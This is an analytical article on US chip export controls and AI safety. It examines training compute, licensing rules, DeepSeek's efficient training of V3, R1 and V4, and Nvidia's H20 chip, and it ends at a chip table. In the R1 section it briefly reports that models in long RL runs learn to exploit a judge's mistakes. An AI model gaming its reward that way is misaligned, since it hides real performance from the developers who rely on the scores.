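# Chip export controls as a limit on which states can train agentic AI

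## Why chip supply could limit who trains AI agents

Chip export controls are legal limits on the sale of advanced computer chips to other countries. Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to obtain a government licence before selling China the chips used to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which also cover Iran, North Korea and the other members of Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. BIS (2023) gave a military purpose for the controls in its main chip rule, writing that advanced AI models could help China design weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks the chips to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

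Research on AI safety offers a different argument for chip export controls. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. Agents that can write software or attack computer networks could do great harm if people used them carelessly or if their developers lost control of them. Training such agents takes large numbers of advanced chips. According to this argument, a state that cannot get the chips cannot build the most dangerous agents, so the supply of chips limits who can.

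### How developers train an agent

Developers build an agent in stages. The leading American laboratories publish little about how they do this, but the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi gave detailed figures in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The larger of its two models has 1.02 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The model uses about 42 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or part of a word.

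In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Xiaomi used 30 trillion tokens, the last 3 trillion of them mixed with images and sound. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. (Computing power in general is called "compute".) A single H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip used as the field's standard for comparison, would need about 300 years for this at 40 per cent of its top speed. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips. These chips must constantly exchange results, so the speed of training depends on the links between them as well as on the chips themselves.

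Xiaomi then trained the model on records of agents at work, and extended the text it could handle at once to a million tokens. After a short round of training on worked examples, Xiaomi used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. At each step of RL, the model tried 1,568 tasks 16 times each, or about 25,000 attempts, in areas such as coding, general office work and cybersecurity. A typical attempt was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. The run used thousands of chips and cost $2.6 million. During the run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

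RL makes different demands on the hardware. In Xiaomi's run, 43.8 per cent of the cost went on producing the attempts and 12.7 per cent on grading them, so more than half went on running models rather than adjusting them. During a long attempt, a chip has to hold the model's parameters and a growing store of intermediate results in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory stacked beside the processor. A chip with too little HBM spends much of its time waiting. Attempts also finish at different moments, which leaves chips idle unless the software keeps giving them new work. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, lists infrastructure for such uneven, many-step attempts among the requirements of agent training, along with large numbers of practice environments and tasks of suitable difficulty, so chips alone are not enough.

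How much more agent does a developer get for more chips? *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of tasks a model passes to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Curves fitted to the early part of a run closely matched its final results, so extra compute improves the pass rate fairly predictably, with diminishing returns as the model nears the ceiling. The same work found that a training method that looks better in small trials can perform worse in large ones. A laboratory short of chips may therefore pick the wrong method as well as train a smaller model.

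### Measuring chips

Export law measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It works half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same at either length. Since October 2023 the main threshold has been a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, with lower limits for chips whose TPP is high for their area.

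Researchers add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100e as its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. By this measure, 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors equal about 278,000 H100e.

Both measures count peak arithmetic speed but leave out memory, on which agents depend heavily. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in plain 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A rule that sorts chips by TPP alone can misjudge how useful a chip is for RL.

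### The size of frontier training today

"Frontier-scale" training uses about as much compute as the leading laboratories' largest runs at the time, so the threshold rises as those runs grow. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, finds that the compute used in frontier language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run for which it has a figure trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX). That run used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 65 times the compute used to pretrain Xiaomi's model.

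Newer models have probably used more training compute. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model called Spud. The estimate is based on 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of their top speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, which gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same figure as the probable training compute of Mythos 5. Both estimates come from outsiders, and neither laboratory has confirmed them.

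Other evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, highlights the statement and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes RL. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. Even so, the figure is low. About 16,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is a large purchase, but far fewer chips than the leading laboratories own or rent.

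However, those laboratories do more than final training runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Yet the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Most of that compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A state with enough chips for one large run might still lack enough for the hundreds of experiments a laboratory needs to learn how to do it. How much this matters depends on how much followers can learn from what the leaders publish.

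Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e), Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total for all AI chips sold worldwide by then at around 20 million H100e.

SpaceX's AI division owns the largest single site by computing speed, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its size at 1.11 million H100e and its cost at $35.8 billion. A training run that used the whole site for three months, again at 40 per cent of top speed, would use nearly 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. In practice, several companies share the site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the New Carlisle site in Indiana,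 which Amazon built and Anthropic uses, as the largest by electrical power, at about 1,037 megawatts against 946 for Colossus 2. For comparison, it puts the city of San Diego's draw at about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Why governments can control chips

A government that wants to influence AI could act on data, algorithms, skilled people or compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for choosing compute. The nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They based their case on four properties of compute.

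Large-scale AI is easy to detect because it needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the class of Microsoft's large Iowa site existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by unplugging it. A published algorithm is much harder to control because anyone can copy it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips are also quantifiable, since officials can count them and look up their speed, which they cannot do with talent.

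The remaining property is the small number of suppliers. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Its factories relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML made these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all high-bandwidth memory. A new company would need years to enter any of these markets.

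Chip design has since become less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, the American firm Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, equivalent in computing power to about 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. But TSMC also manufactures TPUs, so fabrication and lithography remain the tightest bottlenecks.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged limits to the argument. Better algorithms and faster chips lower the barrier over time, some dangerous systems may need little compute, and controls give buyers a reason to evade them or develop their own supply. Control over chips works best before and during training, because a finished model is far harder to contain than the hardware that produced it. Anyone with the file can copy it and run it on relatively few chips.

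### How a licence rule works

BIS keeps a list of goods that need an export licence. AI chips fall under classification number 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The exporter applies, and officials decide under a published policy. The October 2023 rule set a "presumption of denial" for Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China, so officials refuse unless the applicant gives them strong reason not to. The rule set a presumption of approval for the other destinations it covers, but a buyer whose parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country faces the presumption of denial wherever the buyer is.

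Most advanced AI chips never enter the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and other firms assemble them into servers elsewhere in Asia. The US controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which requires a US licence for a foreign-made chip if the chip, or the essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. TSMC depends on American tools and design software, so it cannot lawfully make a chip above the threshold for a Chinese customer without a licence. For the same reason, a trader in a third country who resells an Nvidia server to China without a licence breaks US law.

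The main rules since 2022 are these:

- **October 2022:** BIS requires licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- **October 2023, in force from November:** BIS rewrites the chip thresholds around TPP, closing a gap through which Nvidia had sold China versions with slower links between chips. It also extends the licence requirement to dozens more countries.
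- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the world's countries into three tiers of access. The Trump administration drops it in May, before companies have to comply.
- **April 2025:** Washington requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall below the thresholds, and reverses course that summer.
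- **January 2026:** BIS replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200, a stronger chip.
- **November 2026:** A new rule addresses remote access, in which a customer uses chips in a foreign data centre over a network without importing them.

The same legal powers can also cover AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule was the first to put the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control. The rule's withdrawal did not change the law behind it, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

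### The safety argument in four premises

As a way of keeping dangerous agents out of careless hands, chip controls depend on four premises:

1. Dangerous agents need frontier-scale compute.
2. The controls deny that compute to the states they target.
3. Those states would take less care than the states that keep the chips.
4. Someone puts the delay to use, for instance by making agents safer or by negotiating limits on them.

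The argument needs all four. If one fails, the controls may still serve a military or commercial purpose, but they do little for safety.

Anthropic's disclosure challenges the claim about frontier-scale compute. If models at or near the frontier need only 10²⁶ FLOP, a determined state needs much less compute than the size of the newest data centres suggests. backslashN called this "really bad news" for proposals that rely on monitoring compute. Defenders of the controls could reply that danger rises with capability and that the models that worry people most, such as Mythos, may be the ones that used more compute, though nobody outside the laboratories can yet confirm this.

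The difficulty in denying compute through export controls is enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the rules assume governments can check who uses a chip and for what after its sale, detect resale through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) accept that effectiveness depends on verification, but think governments could introduce useful checks on a chip's location, user and use within about a year. They add that the same checks could help to monitor a future international agreement on AI, which would be one way to use any delay the controls cause.

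Country Group D:5 is a list of countries under arms embargoes, and BIS drew up its policy with Chinese military power in mind. Under the 2023 rule, a country's access to chips does not depend on how well its laboratories test their agents or whether its government supervises them. The states that Washington excludes could also be the ones that would be reckless, but that would be a by-product of a policy with other aims.

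Support for the controls comes largely from American security analysts and some people in AI governance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls work because China cannot replace the chips it loses, since even a hundredfold increase in output by 2027 would leave Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, with less than half of Nvidia's production. Haydn Belfield, one of the 2024 compute paper's main authors, has described the controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for AI chips. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, publicly argued for tightening them.

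The best-known opponent is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who said in May 2025 that the controls had failed and had spurred Chinese competitors on. His company loses sales under the rules, but he is not the only critic. In comments on the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep its own as narrow as it could. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) says the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, but emphasizes how Chinese developers adapted by using chips that complied with the rules, models that needed less compute, and better software. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that reported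 a final training run costing less than $6 million.

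## DeepSeek trains strong models on fewer and weaker chips

DeepSeek's inexpensive training run produced V3, a language model released in December 2024. In January 2025 the company released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company rated V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models. Both V3 and R1 are open-weight models, so anyone can download, run and further train them. Many observers concluded that clever engineering could make up for missing chips and that the export controls had failed.

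DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with the October 2022 rule. The rule required a licence only if a chip was fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia kept the H100's basic design and slowed its links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives the H800's link speed within a server as 400 gigabytes per second, against 900 for the H100. Nvidia also cut the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. The H800 was as fast as the H100 on the 8-bit and 16-bit numbers used for most calculations in AI training.

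The October 2023 rule closed this gap, so Nvidia could no longer sell H800s to China without a licence. Chinese companies kept the ones they already had.

### How V3 saves compute

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters to process each token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Almost every layer contains 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each one suits the token. The eight highest-scoring experts process the token, together with one shared expert that processes every token. V3 so uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

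DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, so a router that favoured a few experts would overload some chips and leave others idle. Earlier models were trained with a penalty for this imbalance, but too large a penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small correction to each expert's score. After each training step, the software lowered the correction for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The correction affected which experts the router picked but not how much weight their results carried.

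Mixture-of-experts models existed before DeepSeek's V3. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites Google's translation model GShard, from 2020, and Mixtral, from January 2024, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough.

V3 also needs less high-bandwidth memory for its "KV cache", the growing store of results from earlier tokens. It keeps a compressed version from which it can recover the fuller results. Each of its 61 layers stores 576 numbers per token at two bytes each, a total of about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 can handle, V3's cache takes up about 9 gigabytes and Llama's about 66, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

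DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications on 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit numbers and which a chip can multiply up to twice as fast. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so if a large group of numbers shares one scale and one of them is much bigger than the rest, the small ones round to almost nothing. To reduce this error, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, using groups of 128 for intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for parameters.

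The H800 also rounds too coarsely when it adds up many 8-bit products. In one test, DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2 per cent. Its software therefore moved the running total to more precise 32-bit units after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25 per cent of that with 16-bit training. Zhao and colleagues write that no large open model had used 8-bit training before V3.

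The H800's slow links were a particular problem for a mixture of experts, because every token must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Without special measures, V3 would have spent about as much time on this traffic as on calculation. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule splits the work into small pieces and runs them in pairs, so that a chip calculates for one batch while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slower network between servers once for each server, then reaches the right chips over the faster links inside. The engineers avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single multiplications across several chips, because it depends on the fast links that the H800 lacks.

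These measures used 20 of the 132 processing units in each H800 to move data instead of doing the model's arithmetic, although a cluster of H100s would have needed some of this too. The 2022 rule slowed DeepSeek's training run somewhat and required a great deal of engineering work, but it did not prevent the run.

### The calculation behind the $5.6 million

Pretraining V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). That is less than half the compute used to train Xiaomi's larger model and about 1/150 of the estimate for Grok 4.

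DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800-hours for all of V3's training, which can be used to check the compute estimate. That is about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion useful operations per second, a third of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers. This rate is normal for a large run, though a little below the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues measured on the cluster.

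Two corrections close the gap. First, the rule of thumb gives 222 billion operations per token but omits most of the computation for attention to earlier tokens, which raises the figure to 250 billion. Second, only 2.664 million of the chip-hours went to pretraining. With both corrections, pretraining took 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, at 386 trillion per second on each chip. At the cluster's measured pace of 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which closely matches the reported pretraining time. The reported hours, speed and model size are consistent, so there is no need to suppose that DeepSeek secretly used a much larger cluster for the run.

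DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying the GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. It stated that this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also omits salaries and does not reflect the cost of buying the cluster.

In one of those experiments, DeepSeek tested whether 8-bit training worked by training a model about the size of V2, V3's predecessor, on roughly a trillion tokens and comparing it with a 16-bit version. At 155 billion operations per token, the figure Zhao and colleagues give for V2, the two runs together would have used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or a twelfth of the compute used to pretrain V3.

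Press coverage often compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American laboratories spend in total. Dario Amodei objected to this comparison in a January 2025 essay. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, in a passage discussed under the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*. By that figure, V3 was several times cheaper to train than an American model of similar ability, not hundreds of times cheaper.

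### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason without worked examples from people.

At each training step, the model attempted 32 problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, 16 times each. A simple program checked every attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code on test cases. It gave equal weight to rewards for correctness and for using the right format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge these attempts because models in long training runs learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, and retraining the judge takes more compute.

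The learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), grades each attempt against the others at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ, its "advantage", sets how strongly training makes such an attempt more or less likely. Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO also limits how far a single step can change the model. An older method, PPO, needs another network to predict how well each attempt will go. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the compute that network would need.

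During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's success rate in a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only the result and the format. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and ran RL. It then trained the model on about 800,000 selected answers and ran another round of RL that also covered helpfulness and safety.

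DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 at its release but included one in the revised paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The table below combines the R1 figures with those for V3, all at $2 per H800-hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
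| Preparing R1's training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

R1-Zero and R1 together cost $294,000, about 5 per cent as much as V3. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for roughly twelve days. As with V3, the total leaves out preliminary experiments, which in this case used a smaller model and older A100 chips. It also leaves out any benefit from the outputs of American models, which OpenAI has alleged DeepSeek used.

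### Why chip controls hardly reach later training

DeepSeek showed with R1 that a developer who already has a strong base model can turn it into a reasoning model for a small fraction of what the base model cost. The parameters of V3, the base model for R1, are public, so a laboratory in any country can download them and train a reasoning model from them without first training its own base model.

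Some further training takes even less compute. DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the 800,000 answers it had collected for R1, and they became good at reasoning without any RL. The answers averaged about 5,400 tokens, so two or three passes over them came to roughly 9 to 13 billion tokens. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, this took about 4 to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of the compute used to pretrain V3.

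The same holds for simple agents. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes the training of a research agent, which searches for information and writes up what it finds. The whole process cost about $1,700, including $180 for the use of other models. An earlier agent of the same kind, DR Tulu, cost more than $30,000. The saving came mainly from more detailed grading, which gave the model more information about each attempt and cut the number of training steps from 1,900 to 140. The RL took 750 chip-hours on eight A100s, or about four days. A licensing system designed to detect purchases of thousands of chips would miss a purchase that small.

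Training stronger agents with RL takes more compute. R1's attempts were limited to 32,768 tokens for most of its training, while a typical attempt in Xiaomi's run was about four times as long. Xiaomi's run cost $2.6 million, nearly nine times what DeepSeek spent on R1. RL's share of the total training cost has probably grown too. If Xiaomi paid as much per operation in pretraining as DeepSeek did, its pretraining cost around $12 million, and RL added about a fifth to that, compared with a twentieth for DeepSeek. As developers make RL runs longer, the later stages of training begin to need the kind of cluster that export controls can affect.

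Controls also affect how many agents a state can run. Zhao and colleagues note that the full V3 model can run at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a consumer graphics card. At that speed, a single attempt of the length Xiaomi used would take up to two hours. That is usable for one agent but far too slow for RL, in which Xiaomi's model made about 25,000 attempts at every step. DeepSeek uses groups of at least 320 H800s to generate V3's answers for its public service. A state with few chips can therefore have a capable agent, but it cannot run thousands of copies or improve the agent much through long RL runs.

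Later training also cannot easily overcome the limits of the base model. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reported that V3.2, a later model in the V3 family, knew less about the world than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", even though it had more compute for later training and reasoning scores similar to GPT-5's. DeepSeek planned to use more compute for pretraining. V3.2 was also worse at complex tasks, which the company gave as a reason to improve both the base model and later training.

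Controls on China's chips can also affect other states in Group D:5. If Iranian or North Korean developers build on Chinese open-weight models, limits on Chinese pretraining also limit how good those models are, though developers can still use the ones already released.

### What more efficient training does for each side

A laboratory that can train a strong model with a tenth of the usual compute still needs more than a tenth of the chips to keep up, because its competitors are improving too. Pilz, Heim and Brown explained this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), more than a year before V3.

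Training can be described in two steps. First, an investment i buys a number of operations b, which depends on the price and speed of chips, so b = f_h(i). Those operations then produce a level of performance p, which depends on the quality of the algorithms, so p = f_a(b). Combining the two gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). As chips and algorithms improve, the same investment yields higher performance.

More efficient training has an "access effect" and a "performance effect". The access effect is that any given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every budget, including the largest, achieves higher performance. When a new method makes an ability possible, the developers with the most compute get it first. Smaller developers get it as costs fall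 further, but by then the leaders have more capable models.

Export controls act on b, the number of operations available, and leave published algorithms alone. Their effect in this model is a delay, and a simple calculation shows what its length depends on. Let s be the follower's compute as a share of the leader's, g the factor by which algorithms improve each year, and h the factor by which the follower's compute grows each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after T years, where

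T = ln(1/s) / ln(g × h)

If algorithms get three times as efficient each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no way to buy more chips needs 2.1 years to reach the leader's current level. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, as compute for frontier training runs has, it needs about ten months. On these assumptions, a tenfold shortage of chips delays the follower but doesn't permanently stop it from reaching a given level, though efficiency alone never closes the gap with the leader.

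The real gap could be narrower or wider. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling, because further improvement helps them little while others catch up. If a dangerous ability needs only a fixed level of skill, a state that reaches that level two years late still gains the ability. Leaders can also give away their advantage by publishing a model's parameters. But they can afford more researchers and increasingly keep their best methods secret, so followers may not get every improvement. DeepSeek, a follower, made its own improvements with V3 and then published them for everyone, including American laboratories that have far more chips to use them on.

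Amodei made a similar argument in his essay. He saw V3 as an expected step in a long-running decline in costs, and wrote that companies respond to such a decline by training more capable models instead of spending less. If each chip yields more ability, a country with millions of chips gains more than a country with thousands, so he thought DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. His company competes with DeepSeek, but the growth of American training runs since then has borne him out. A commenter on LessWrong objected that he had said too little about R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test considered much more significant than R1. The criticism is fair, because R1-Zero showed how to get reasoning from a base model with no human examples and little compute, while the case for controls rests on the cost of pretraining.

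Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips, but report that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the actual number to just over two thousand. They say they managed with so few by testing each new technique at length on small models, doing as little tuning as possible at large scale, and then combining everything in a single full run. This approach was cheap, and V3's run never had to restart from an earlier point. However, it leaves little room for mistakes and only works if techniques that succeed in small models also succeed in large ones.

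Recent research gives some reason to doubt that assumption. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual improvements to language-model training. Most made training more efficient by about the same factor at every scale, and all of those tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined. Two changes mattered far more, and both helped large models more than small ones. One was the move from an older type of network to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Measured logarithmically, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total efficiency gain at the scale of 2023's largest models. The paper concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little.

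That estimate relies on extrapolating from small experiments to much larger models. It also applies more to very small developers than to DeepSeek, which already has the transformer and the better rule and trains at a scale where both help. The risk for DeepSeek is that the next big improvement might show its value only in training runs or experiments that need more compute than it has.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, suggests that algorithms may improve faster at reproducing existing abilities than at creating new ones. This would favour followers, because the access effect would outpace the performance effect and the delay from a given shortage of chips would shrink. *GATE* lists this possibility among the limits of its assumptions but does not measure the effect, so its size remains an open question.

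### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek kept building on V3's design for more than a year. R1, V3.1 and V3.2 were all based on it, and V4 was the first new architecture, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, uses 13 billion per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens.

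By the rule of thumb, training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3, and training V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter less than V3. V4-Flash's base model still did better than V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek had passed its earlier level with less compute, which is the access effect. It then used its extra compute to train V4-Pro, a larger and better model, which is the performance effect.

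V4's main innovation reduces the computation and memory needed to process long texts, which matters most for agents. A standard model uses every earlier token to process each new one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. V4 alternates between two kinds of layer that avoid most of this work. One kind merges small groups of earlier tokens into single entries and uses only the most relevant entries. The other merges much larger groups and uses all the entries. Both also keep the most recent tokens in full. At a length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's operations per token and 10 per cent of its memory for stored results. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 per cent. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that V4 stores about 2 per cent as much as a common conventional design.

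These savings are largest in the most expensive part of agent training, running the model, which accounted for more than half the cost of Xiaomi's RL run. They also ease the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained a single model to match all of them.

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, and rates it slightly below them as an agent. V4-Pro's pretraining used about a fiftieth of the estimated compute for Grok 4, and less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anthropic gives as the upper limit for most of its 2026 models. At the speed DeepSeek measured for V3, 6,000 H800s could do that much computation in under two months. To prevent a run of this size, controls would have to stop a laboratory from getting even 6,000 chips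 of a type that Nvidia sold in China until late 2023. Looser controls can still reduce how many experiments the laboratory can do before the run and how much RL it can do afterwards.

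## The H20 and H200 chips that Washington banned and then allowed

After the October 2023 rule stopped Chinese laboratories from buying H800s, Nvidia replaced the chip with the H20, which it began shipping in February 2024. The H20 was too slow at arithmetic to be attractive for pretraining, but it could move data between its memory and its processor faster than the H100, which made it well suited to running agents and training them with RL. Washington banned the H20, soon allowed it again, and later opened the way for exports of the much stronger H200. By then, Beijing was more reluctant to allow imports of the chips than Washington was to allow their export.

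### A slow chip with fast memory

The October 2023 rule set no limits on memory, so Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about 15 per cent of the H200's, according to ChinaTalk, and gave it plenty of high-bandwidth memory. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is about half the main threshold and just under 2,400, where one of the rule's lower limits for dense chips begins.

The table gives rounded figures from Nvidia's specifications. The H20, H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B300 is the strongest chip in the next generation, Blackwell.

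| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 |

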